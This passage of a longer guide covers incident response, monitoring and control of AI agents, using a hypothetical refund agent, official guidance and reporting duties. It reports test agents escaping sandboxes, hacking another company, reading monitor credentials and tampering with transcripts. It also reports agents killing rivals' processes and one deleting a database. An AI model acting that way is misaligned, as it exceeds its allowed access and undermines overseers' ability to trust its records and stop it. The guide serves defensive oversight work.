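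Running the agents again can show how one change affects the rate of a behaviour, provided that there are enough repeats. OpenAI did this when it compared how often models attacked surrounding systems with and without the instructions from its products. But it is difficult to recreate an event in which 1,200 agents influenced one another over several days. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the model that had driven the attack after the incident. That was good containment, but it prevented Wijk and colleagues from testing their explanations on that model.

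An operator with a single agent is in a better position because it can rerun its saved cases many times, as the shop did with the lamp tickets. But replays cannot establish what caused a mistake in a particular run. Even if the agent often makes the same mistake without the lamp note, the note may still have prompted it in one of that weekend's runs.

### Records outside the agent's reach

Agents had interfered with about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, making them inaccurate in places. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts at interference it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, so the two accounts do not fully agree. Either way, an operator cannot assume that a trace is accurate just because software produced it automatically.

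The main protection is to keep the records where the agent cannot change them. Software outside the agent's environment should record each tool call as it passes through and send it immediately to a separate store. The agent should have no credential for that store, and neither should any system that the agent can reach. The last condition matters because the 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for the tool that monitored them.

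The timing of copies also matters. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they could not rule it out. Copying the board continuously would have shown whether the messages had been altered.

Operators should also compare traces with records that other systems keep. Hugging Face did this when it matched the agents' logs with its own. The shop could run a nightly program to check that every refund appears in both the trace and the payment company's log, with the same order number and amount. If the trace records a refund as successful, but the payment company never processed it, the shop should find out whether the payment system failed, the agent's software made an error or something altered the record.

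Such a comparison covers only actions that are also recorded in another system. Nobody else has a copy of the notes the agent read from its memory, and the model vendor may not keep the reasoning. The shop has only its own record of those parts of the trace, so it most needs to store them where the agent can't reach them.

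## Autumn 2026: official guidance, reporting duties and outside scrutiny

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. By then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer.

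### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an occurrence that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

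"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker plants instructions in a support ticket and the agent obeys them, the agencies count the action as instructed. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. This fits their distinction between control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, and cybersecurity incidents, in which a system is the target, because an agent that obeys an attacker's text is first a target. The categories can overlap. If an agent breaks into another company's systems during a control incident, that company has a cybersecurity incident.

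In the lamp run, the customer who asked for a refund on "the other one that came broken" was not an adversary, and the shop had told its agent to refund only damaged or missing goods, so the nine mistaken refunds were uninstructed. It is less clear whether $640 is "significant". The agencies advise organisations to set their own severity scores and have left further work on scoring for later.

Suppose instead that a fraudster had hidden the words "refund every order" in the ticket. The payment log would show the same eleven refunds, but the event would no longer be a control incident. The shop needs the trace to tell the two apart, but it should pause refunds before it knows which one happened. The distinction matters more for the repair, because after an injection the shop has to find who planted the text and how it reached the agent, while an uninstructed action suggests a fault in the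 instructions, the tools or the model.

Four days later, the NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely in a press release, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent. That description would cover a payment that an attacker induced, which the guidance excludes. An operator writing an incident policy should use the guidance's definition.

### Whom the practices address

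The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they were thinking especially of unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. In the guidance, the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that use such agents. In its press release, however, the NSA strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

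The refund agent is very different from the case the advice was written for. Its runs last seconds, and it uses a commercial model with the vendor's safeguards. Some of the advice does not apply to the shop, such as watching for ways to copy the model's weights, which the shop does not have. Much of the rest costs little and would have helped with the incidents described so far.

### The ten practices

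Two of the practices concern preparation. The advice on technical controls begins with familiar measures. Operators should limit access to what the task needs, state the task's bounds in the instructions, and allow network traffic only to listed addresses through a monitored gateway. Other measures deal more directly with agents that cooperate or leave things behind for later runs. Where possible, operators should use infrastructure once and discard it, and let agents communicate only through intended channels. They should also map the places where an agent could store something that outlasts its run. OpenAI's test agents had used a shared package store both to communicate and to leave things for later runs.

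The agencies advise organisations to assume, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. This is a stricter standard than most companies apply to conventional software. A program that manages domain names uses its token only for that purpose, so a token with overly broad permissions can stay in a file for years without causing harm, but the PocketOS agent found such a token and used it to delete a database.

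Operators should also write a control policy that sets out how to respond to each of several defined scenarios, and build software to enforce it automatically. The shop's software could suspend payments when a run attempts a third refund, and stop the whole workflow when the payment log contains a refund with no matching trace.

People and AI systems should both try to defeat these controls before the organisation relies on them, but AI systems should do so only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. Johnson reads this as a warning against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain other models, although the passage he quotes concerns only the testing of controls. There is still good reason for his wider concern. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and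 restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to review.

An organisation should also prepare the people involved by deciding what counts as an incident or a near-miss, running drills, giving outsiders a way to report incidents, and working with independent auditors. The shop might run an hour-long drill on a Sunday, in which someone announces that lamp refunds have tripled and the staff find out whether anyone on duty can pause the refund tool.

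For detection, the agencies recommend monitoring for unexpected activity, and validating and securing the monitors. If a monitor raises no alerts for a month, the agent may be behaving well or the monitor may have stopped working. The shop can test the monitor by making three refunds in one run on a dummy account and checking that the alert arrives. Monitors need securing because an agent with enough access can interfere with them. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July included credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

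The two practices for response are to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. They are listed in that order, but an operator whose agent is issuing a refund every second should not put off stopping it until the evidence has been collected and analysed. According to Johnson, the agencies want companies to have policies on when to take a model or a test offline. Such a policy might have given the on-call staff who saw OpenAI's agents scanning an internal network on June 27 less discretion to let the evaluation continue.

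The only recovery practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Johnson reports that executives should be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and should decide only after being briefed on the risks. OpenAI's restart on July 7 supports this, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board, which other staff had already found.

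The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. NIST's slides from the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish notifying from sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority about a particular event. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that others can learn from the event and prevent the next one. Other operators learn nothing from a confidential report to the government.

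### The organisations that agents harm

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The list of practices gives this objection some support, since most of them concern the developer's own controls, staff, monitors and decisions. But one of the ten covers coordination with affected parties, and the preparatory practices include the channel for outside reports.

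Such a channel helps only a victim that already suspects whose agent was responsible. In July, Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI contacted it about the stolen credentials. The company that runs the agents usually has better evidence of where they came from, so it has to make contact. A developer that finds another company's credentials among its agents' files should tell the owner at once, as OpenAI did on July 20, and say which systems the agents reached and when.

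The agencies' emphasis is defensible, because preventing an escape protects outsiders better than any notice afterwards, and only the developer can prevent it. For the victim, the event is also an ordinary intrusion, and guidance on those has existed for years. But that guidance does not help with the cost, and voluntary practices cannot settle who should pay it. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure after an attack that began in another company's test.

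The agencies consider the division of responsibility unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from November 2, announces a report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. The future work it lists includes updating SP 800-61 and clarifying responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users, though an organisation in Hugging Face's position was none of these when the agents arrived.

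For the shop, the affected parties are its customers and its payment company. The shop can give both an address for reporting odd behaviour by the agent, and have a person read the reports. A customer who receives an unexplained refund may notice the fault before the shop does.

### CISA's call for faster containment

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) covers attackers' use of software such as ARTEX and PentAGI, which uses AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The attackers use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but they move faster and reach more organisations. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, dates CISA's alert to November 30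 and reports that the FBI promoted its own six-step approach, Countershift, a day later.

CISA's most useful advice for operators of agents is that each organisation should name the people who may contain an incident and let them use actions it has approved and tested beforehand. Eddy (2026) also highlights this advance authorisation in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

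Suppose that revoking the shop's payments key takes one minute, but the engineer on duty first needs 40 minutes to reach the finance manager for permission. During that wait, the agent could issue 2,400 refunds at the rate of the lamp run, unless another limit stopped it. If permission had been agreed in advance, the agent could issue about 60 before the key was revoked.

Such an agreement has to be specific. The finance manager might let the engineer revoke the key whenever the payment log shows refunds without traces, and agree in advance that the returns department will also stop until it has a new key. Testing shows whether the payment company refuses the old key after a minute. Only the manager should be able to approve a restart, because a mistaken restart can repeat the incident, which is worse than delaying some refunds for an hour with an unnecessary pause.

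CISA also recommends sending logs to a separate platform that defenders protect from tampering, practising evidence collection, and watching for bursts of activity and disabled security tools. These signs would also fit a malfunction in an operator's own agent, though the alert is not about such agents. In the first hour of an incident, responders may not know whose agent they are dealing with.

### Binding duties on logs and reports

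Neither CISA's alert nor the ten practices bind private companies. Legal duties are narrower, and most fall on the companies that develop AI. The table lists the main ones as of early December 2026. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

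| Rule | Who | Duty | Period or deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that it records events automatically | The system's whole life | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control | At least six months | As for Article 12 |
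| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control; tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents | At least six months for logs; immediately for incidents | As for Article 12 |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitor how the system performs in use | The system's whole life | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2, 2026 |
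| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Planned US rule under CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure | Report substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments to CISA | 72 hours for incidents; 24 hours for payments | Not final in late September 2026 |

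The later European dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 73, the duty to report serious incidents, has nevertheless applied since August 2026. On paper, that duty starts 16 months before the duty to keep the logs that a report would draw on.

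The last row of the table shows how uncertain such dates can be. In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that the final rule, which had already missed a deadline set by law, was expected in September. On September 28, Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) still described key details as uncertain.

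An ordinary company that uses an agent has few of these duties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies that train the largest models, so they don't cover the shop. The articles of the AI Act in the table apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, credit decisions and certain regulated products, but not AI for kettle refunds.

From December 2027, an employer in the EU whose agent ranks job applicants will have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months. If the employer builds the agent itself on a vendor's model and uses it under its own name, it also becomes a provider and will have to monitor the system and report serious incidents. The planned US rule would require a power company to report a substantial cyber incident whether or not an agent was involved.

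Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents through a separate route, to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's code of practice for these models describes how. This route matters more than Article 73 for an event like the one in July, because the agents were running on general-purpose models in a test and were not part of a high-risk product.

Companies outside all these rules still need to consider the EU's data protection law if their traces contain personal data about people in the EU. That law requires them to collect no more personal data than they need, which limits how much they can keep for a possible investigation.

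### What a report about a hijacked agent needs

Meeting the legal minimum may leave an investigator with very little evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act's logging rules do not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. The six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short for an attack through the agent's memory, because the operator may lawfully have deleted the trace that shows where a planted note came from. Under Article 73, a provider need not report that an attacker has taken over its agent unless serious harm follows.

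Two of the paper's authors listed what a report should contain, using input from 23 experts in universities and industry. The list is for security incidents, in which someone attacks an agent, but they expect that the part describing the agent could also be used when the agent itself causes the incident. Existing forms did not suit either case well. Forms for AI systems are often designed for a single input that produced a single bad output, whereas an agent's incident unfolds over many model calls, tool calls and memory reads. Forms for conventional security incidents are designed for cases in which an attacker exploited a weakness in a system and the system's operator was the victim. An agent's components may each work as designed but do harm in combination, and that combination may never have existed during testing because the agent chose its tools during the run.

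For several fields, the list therefore separates what the design allowed from what the agent did. The table fills in three such pairs for the shop's lamp note, on the assumption that a fraudster had planted it:

| Subject | What the design allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Refunds up to $100 without approval | 90 wrong refunds over three days, none with approval |
| Tools | Read tickets, find orders, issue refunds, save and read notes | One note saved, then read in 96 runs that issued 118 refunds |
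| Agents involved | One refund agent | The same agent throughout, with no sub-agents |

If the two columns differ because the agent made a payment without the approval the design required, someone or something got around a control. If the columns match, as they do for the shop, the design itself was too permissive and the shop has to change it.

Other fields cover the messages between agent and user, the model's reasoning, the source and version of outside data, everything the agent read from or wrote to memory, and its actions on the operating system. The report should also identify the account the agent used, the chain of delegation behind it, and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted components. For multi-agent systems, it should include the messages between agents and the protocols they used. Ezell and colleagues' earlier framework focuses on incidents other than attacks. The list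 adds to it memory reads and writes, to reveal tampering, and delegation and trust boundaries, to show where a breach began.

The list also includes the authentication tokens the agent used. As in a trace, an operator should enter only an identifier for each token.

Pustozerova and colleagues call the scheme preliminary. They have not tested it on a set of real incidents, and they leave open which fields should be mandatory and how much activity before and after an incident a company should record. A long form may also discourage small operators from reporting. The shop could fill in most of the fields from the traces it already needs for its own investigations, but a company that keeps only OpenTelemetry's defaults could not.

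Reports create risks as well. An attacker might provoke an incident at a company to make it disclose confidential information in its report. If an agent writes the report, someone who controls that agent could hide data in the report or leave events out. A competitor can also submit a batch of invented reports, subtract them from the published totals, and learn something about the real report that remains.

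Pustozerova and colleagues therefore suggest that companies keep more evidence than they disclose, and that the level of detail depend on the reader. A court might need nearly everything, while a public report could consist of fixed categories with no narrative. The categories need to be broad enough that an unusual combination does not identify the company, but specific enough to be useful to other operators. For example, another shop could work out what to check from "wrong refunds through agent memory" but not from "financial loss involving AI".

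### Assessors, auditors and courts

Companies choose much of what goes into their own reports, so outsiders need a way to check those reports. In July and August, OpenAI admitted three investigators for six days. By the autumn, two developers had moved towards giving outsiders standing access.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential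 information and request delays.

Standing access removes one weakness of the summer's investigation, which began only after the damage was done. An assessor who already has access when staff find an unexplained message board can ask about it that week. But the agreed scope still matters, because an assessor allowed to study models but not management decisions would have been no better placed to ask why the evaluation continued after June 27.

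Johnson also reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a small group of little-known non-profits and research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research. Critics ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity or incident response firms. These firms have experience with evidence and intrusions, and would probably have recognised the danger of shared credentials quickly. They have less experience in reading a model's reasoning, which is how Wijk and colleagues corrected the explanation of the agents' motive. The best team for an event like July's would include both kinds of specialist.

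Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before they know the standards.

Courts and regulators can examine a company's conduct without its invitation. California sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The May and June alerts are likely to matter to that claim because they bear on what OpenAI could have foreseen. A lawsuit can also compel a company to produce records that it left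 out of a voluntary investigation, though this may take years, and the parties may settle before the public sees much of the evidence.

Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report on December 4 that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps starting that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026), some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers would not cover testing, the setting in which these agents did the most damage.

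### Who decides what to redact

Both companies' arrangements let the company under examination remove material from the assessors' reports. One reason is that a report on an intrusion may contain working credentials, customers' data or an unrepaired weakness, and the company's staff are often the only people who can recognise all of them. The right to redact also makes companies more willing to open their records. Pustozerova and colleagues mention the Biological Weapons Convention, where fear of exposing trade secrets contributed to under-reporting. If assessors could publish anything, a developer might show them less, and readers could not tell what had been withheld from the assessors.

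The objection is that the company also has the most to hide. "Confidential information" can include a stolen key, but also an internal message advising against stopping a test. Readers cannot judge whether a redaction was fair without seeing what it removed. Delays can also do harm, since other operators may need a warning within days. An assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason not to contest every deletion, a pressure that Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in their own work.

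A company has good reason to redact secrets, personal data and weaknesses that attackers could still use, but much less reason to redact its own decisions, such as who received an alert and what they did about it. Anthropic's limit to "narrow" redactions is better in this respect than a general right to remove confidential information, although much depends on who decides what is narrow.

Some safeguards would add little burden for the companies. Each report could mark where the company removed something and briefly give the reason. The assessors could state whether a deletion affected their conclusions, as Wijk and colleagues did. A delay could expire on a fixed date unless the company shows that a weakness is still unfixed. If a passage is disputed, an arbitrator whom neither side can dismiss could read the full text. European aviation rules are a partial precedent. They require reports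 of safety occurrences, but they also require the removal of identifying details and protect the people who report, so a duty to disclose can coexist with limits on what the public sees.

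## 2026: going from one workflow to many

So far, the whole shop has helped oversee the refund agent. The engineer who built it is available, the finance manager notices when lamp refunds triple, and the staff read enough traces to know what an ordinary run looks like. Larger companies are moving beyond this stage. *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

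Suppose the shop grows into a retailer with sixty workflows, each as busy as the first. Its agents also check invoices, reorder stock, set prices, write product pages and sort job applications. Together they complete 12,000 runs a day.

### What stops working

Nobody can know sixty workflows as well as one engineer knew the refund agent, and the people who built them change jobs. The person on duty on a Sunday night may be looking at the invoice agent for the first time, with no idea whether forty rejected invoices is a lot. "If something goes wrong, where am I going to go trace it?" asks Pez Nikpour of the consulting firm Slalom, interviewed in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026). The retailer has to write down what an experienced owner would know, including what a normal day looks like. A daily total is too coarse for this, because the lamp note's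 roughly 30 wrong refunds a day could look like a busy weekend in the total but would stand out in a count of lamp refunds.

A spreadsheet of keys also fails. With four credentials per workflow, as the refund agent had, the retailer holds 240. Replacing each one every three months would mean 960 changes a year. If people forget to record one change in twenty, 48 entries a year become wrong, and an engineer may not find out which ones until an incident. The software that issues the credentials should therefore update the records itself.

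A response plan that names one engineer relies on incidents coming one at a time. If each of the retailer's sixty workflows has a serious incident every sixty days on average, the retailer has an average of one a day. If the incidents are independent, two or more will begin on the same day about 26% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a shared key or model can cause trouble in many workflows at once. Checking the lamp refunds alone took ten hours, so the retailer needs a rota and a rule for which incident to handle first.

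### How many people it takes to read the traces

Someone at the shop could read 20 random runs a day in under two hours. Reading as many for each of sixty workflows means 1,200 traces a day. Each trace now takes six minutes instead of five because reviewers keep switching between jobs, so the total is 120 hours, or the full working day of 15 people.

A monitor reduces the work considerably. As before, the table assumes that 0.5% of runs are bad, and that the monitor catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad run they read.

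| What people read each day | Traces | Hours | Bad runs found | Bad runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 12,000 | 1,200 | 60 | 0 |
| 20 random runs from each workflow | 1,200 | 120 | 6 | 54 |
| Runs that the monitor flags | 287 | 29 | 48 | 12 |

Four people could manage the flagged runs. But the monitor would still miss twelve failed runs a day, or 360 a month, and these are probably not a random mixture. If it cannot detect a certain kind of mistake, it may miss that kind every day. Finding out still requires reading unflagged runs at random. Reading five a day from each workflow would take another 30 hours a day and turn up a missed failure about once every three days.

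The Anthropic paper *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable figures for a real monitor. Claude assesses each conversation right after responding, which takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the text. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. At rates of 78% and 1%, the retailer would have about 166 traces to read, or 17 hours' work, and would miss 13 bad runs. However, the method is meant to detect users who misuse the model, which is a different task from detecting that an agent misread an honest request. The 78% also measures agreement with another model, which itself makes mistakes.

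### Failures that involve several workflows

Shared credentials do more harm as more workflows use them. If twelve workflows read customer records with one database key, the retailer cannot revoke one faulty agent's access without stopping the other eleven. Retool, which sells software for building agents, describes a related problem it calls permission bleed in *Who's watching the agents?*. An agent gets access for one job and keeps it for everything it does later. When the agent hands a task to another agent, it can pass on that access without anyone's approval.

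Retool also points out that ten agents have 45 possible connections between them, while sixty have 1,770. Most pairs will never interact, so these counts exaggerate the problem, but somebody still has to find out which pairs do.

One agent's error can also become another's input. Suppose the refund agent marks intact lamps as damaged. The stock agent writes them off, the purchasing agent orders replacements, and the pricing agent raises the price because stock looks low. The last three agents acted sensibly on the data they had, so a reviewer who read their traces separately would approve all of them. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that a single agent can make a wrong decision and worsen it with further actions, but in this example other agents take those actions. To trace the unnecessary order back to the refund agent, an investigator needs each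 stock record to include the ID of the run that last changed it.

Using a second agent to check the first helps less if both run on the same model. A checker that catches 80% of errors misses 20 in 100 if its mistakes are independent of the first agent's. If the two share a blind spot that covers half of the errors, it misses those 50 and 10 of the other 50. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some reason to expect shared blind spots. According to a Chinese summary of the research, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), agents built on the same model tended to make the same important choices. Most groups also had trouble combining the relevant facts when these were scattered among several agents. Even the best chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts.

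Agents can also work against each other. Anthropic found that they cooperate well when one uses another as a tool, with clear inputs and outputs, but do worse as long-lived equals with separate goals. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents sharing a computer system each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. Within four hours of noticing one another, they concluded that their rivals were interfering deliberately and began killing each other's processes. The retailer could accidentally create a milder conflict by telling one agent to clear old stock and another to protect profit margins, and letting both edit prices.

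*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act for different users and share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For food orders, blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages rescued more failed orders than simply trying again. The retailer could similarly let only one agent change prices and have the others send it requests.

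### When the model changes

A model update can affect all sixty workflows in the same week. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, describes several ways the model behaves differently from earlier ones and gives separate advice on approvals, turns that end before the work is done, and instructions written for earlier models. An operator whose approval rules exist only in an agent's instructions has to retest them after an update.

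The software around the model can become outdated too. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could process, so engineers made the software clear that text periodically. A later model, Opus 4.5, no longer needed this fix. With sixty workflows, the retailer may have dozens of such fixes, and the engineers who remember why they were added may have left.

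Suppose an update has a 5% chance of making any given workflow noticeably worse. The chance that at least one of the sixty gets worse is then about 95%, and on average three will. To find them, the retailer could keep 20 test cases for each workflow and run each case ten times, which comes to 12,000 test runs, as many as on a normal working day. Software can grade the runs that have a checkable result, such as a refund of the right amount.

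It is safer to update a few low-risk workflows at a time and leave the rest on the old version for as long as the vendor offers it. If the monitor uses the same model, the retailer should update the monitor separately. Otherwise, when flags increase, nobody will know whether the agents got worse or the monitor got stricter.

### Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents

Companies accept these difficulties because groups of agents can accomplish a lot. 冷眸 recounts that in Anthropic's August experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately found 21, with about a quarter as much output text. Within the same core directories, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so each method found some that the other missed.

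*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team. In September, dozens of Anthropic's agents had taken 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with a researcher directing them and a platform designed for such work. In what Martin calls a toy experiment, a lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of the new model, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without the researcher or the platform. They had general-purpose tools, a list of 60 statements to prove and some material from the earlier attempt.

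Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. A gateway outside the sandboxes passed the agents' requests to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed all the agents' actions afterwards. Separate sandboxes also had a practical advantage, since more than half of the 100-agent runs on a single machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to be stopped or restarted.

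OpenAI's test agents had improvised a message board in a store meant for software packages. Martin's agents had an official place to communicate, which they reached through a gateway they didn't control. The retailer could route its agents' requests through a similar gateway to record and block them in one place.

But the task was unusually well suited to a large team. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language where a computer checks every step, so a faulty proof could not pass as finished work for others to build on. The retailer has no such check for whether a lamp is broken. The 1,000 agents also shared a single goal, while sixty workflows have different owners and sometimes conflicting aims. The finished proof shows that agents can do difficult work under strict limits, but it is weaker evidence that these limits would hold if the agents tried to get around them.

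### Registries and risk tiers

An agent registry is the operator's list of its agents, with the owner, purpose, tools and credentials of each. With many workflows, each entry also needs a deputy owner, the model version, the normal daily range, and the workflows that supply data to the agent or use its output. With those connected workflows listed, the retailer would have known to check its stock orders after the lamp error.

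The six agencies advise denying access to unregistered agents, which the retailer can do by making its credential service refuse them. This doesn't catch an agent that works through an employee's browser session or an old key, so someone still has to look for unregistered agents in network and payment logs.

Risk tiers determine how much attention each workflow gets. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on interviews that Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud and AI services, held with 154 executives. The Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts projects using a classification tree, with questions about whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a human needs to take part. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls.

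The monitor flags about five runs a day in each of the retailer's workflows, and reading a trace takes six minutes.

| Tier | What the agent may do | Workflows | Traces read per workflow each day | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Read internal data and write drafts for employees | 40 | 1 random, and the most suspicious quarter of those flagged | 9 |
| Medium | Send messages and change records that staff can restore | 15 | 4 random and all flagged | 13 |
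| High | Pay money, delete data or help to choose job applicants | 5 | 20 random and all flagged | 12 |

The total is 34 hours a day instead of 120. In exchange, the retailer accepts that it will miss many poor drafts, which is reasonable if employees read drafts before using them. If employees have stopped reading them, those workflows belong in a higher tier. A low-risk agent whose output goes straight to a high-risk agent also belongs in a higher tier.

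The tier should also determine permissions. For instance, the high tier might require a separate short-lived credential for each agent, a daily spending limit that the payment system enforces, and a person's approval for large payments. AWS recommends setting such limits outside the agent, because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules".

### Shared services and the ability to pause

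If each team records traces in its own way, nobody can search all sixty workflows after an incident. A shared tracing service lets an investigator find which runs in any workflow read a certain customer's record on a given day. A shared credential service lets the investigator find which runs used a certain key and revoke that key everywhere. But these services are also new targets, and a thief who broke into the credential service could get all 240 credentials. The retailer should store traces and credentials in separate systems with different administrators, and no agent should be able to change the records in either system.

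The retailer must be able to pause a single agent, every agent that uses a certain model or key, or all agents at once. It must also know how each pause will affect other workflows. If someone pauses the agent that counts stock, the purchasing agent will keep ordering based on old figures unless they pause that agent too.

The staff can only find out whether the switches work by testing them. If they paused one workflow a week, they would need almost fourteen months to test all sixty, so they should start with the high tier and test those agents every month. In each test, they can measure the time between the pause and the last action that goes through. A full stop is harder to rehearse while customers are waiting, so they may have to use a copy of the systems or a quiet hour at night.

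### Evidence before an agent gains autonomy

AWS advises operators to start new agents with human approval, widen their autonomy once they prove reliable, and keep the option to narrow it again. "Treat it like probation for a new hire," its report recommends. The comparison is limited because a new employee who handles small refunds well has probably shown judgment that applies to large ones, but an agent may handle the two quite differently.

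Suppose the refund agent's owner wants to raise its limit from $100 to $250. Reviewers have read 600 random runs in a month without finding a failure, which suggests a failure rate of at most 0.5%. But if only 24 of those runs involved refunds above $80, the failure rate for those refunds could be almost 12% by the same calculation. For a month, the agent could recommend what to do about larger refunds while people decide without seeing its recommendations. If its recommendations match their decisions in all 150 cases, the upper limit on its error rate for larger refunds falls to about 2%.

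With many workflows, some agents will also pass the test by luck. A test at 95% confidence passes one in twenty agents whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, so if all sixty were at the limit, about three would pass. The retailer should therefore keep reviewing each agent closely for some weeks after it gains autonomy, and repeat the test when the model changes.

### Expanding, holding or retiring a workflow

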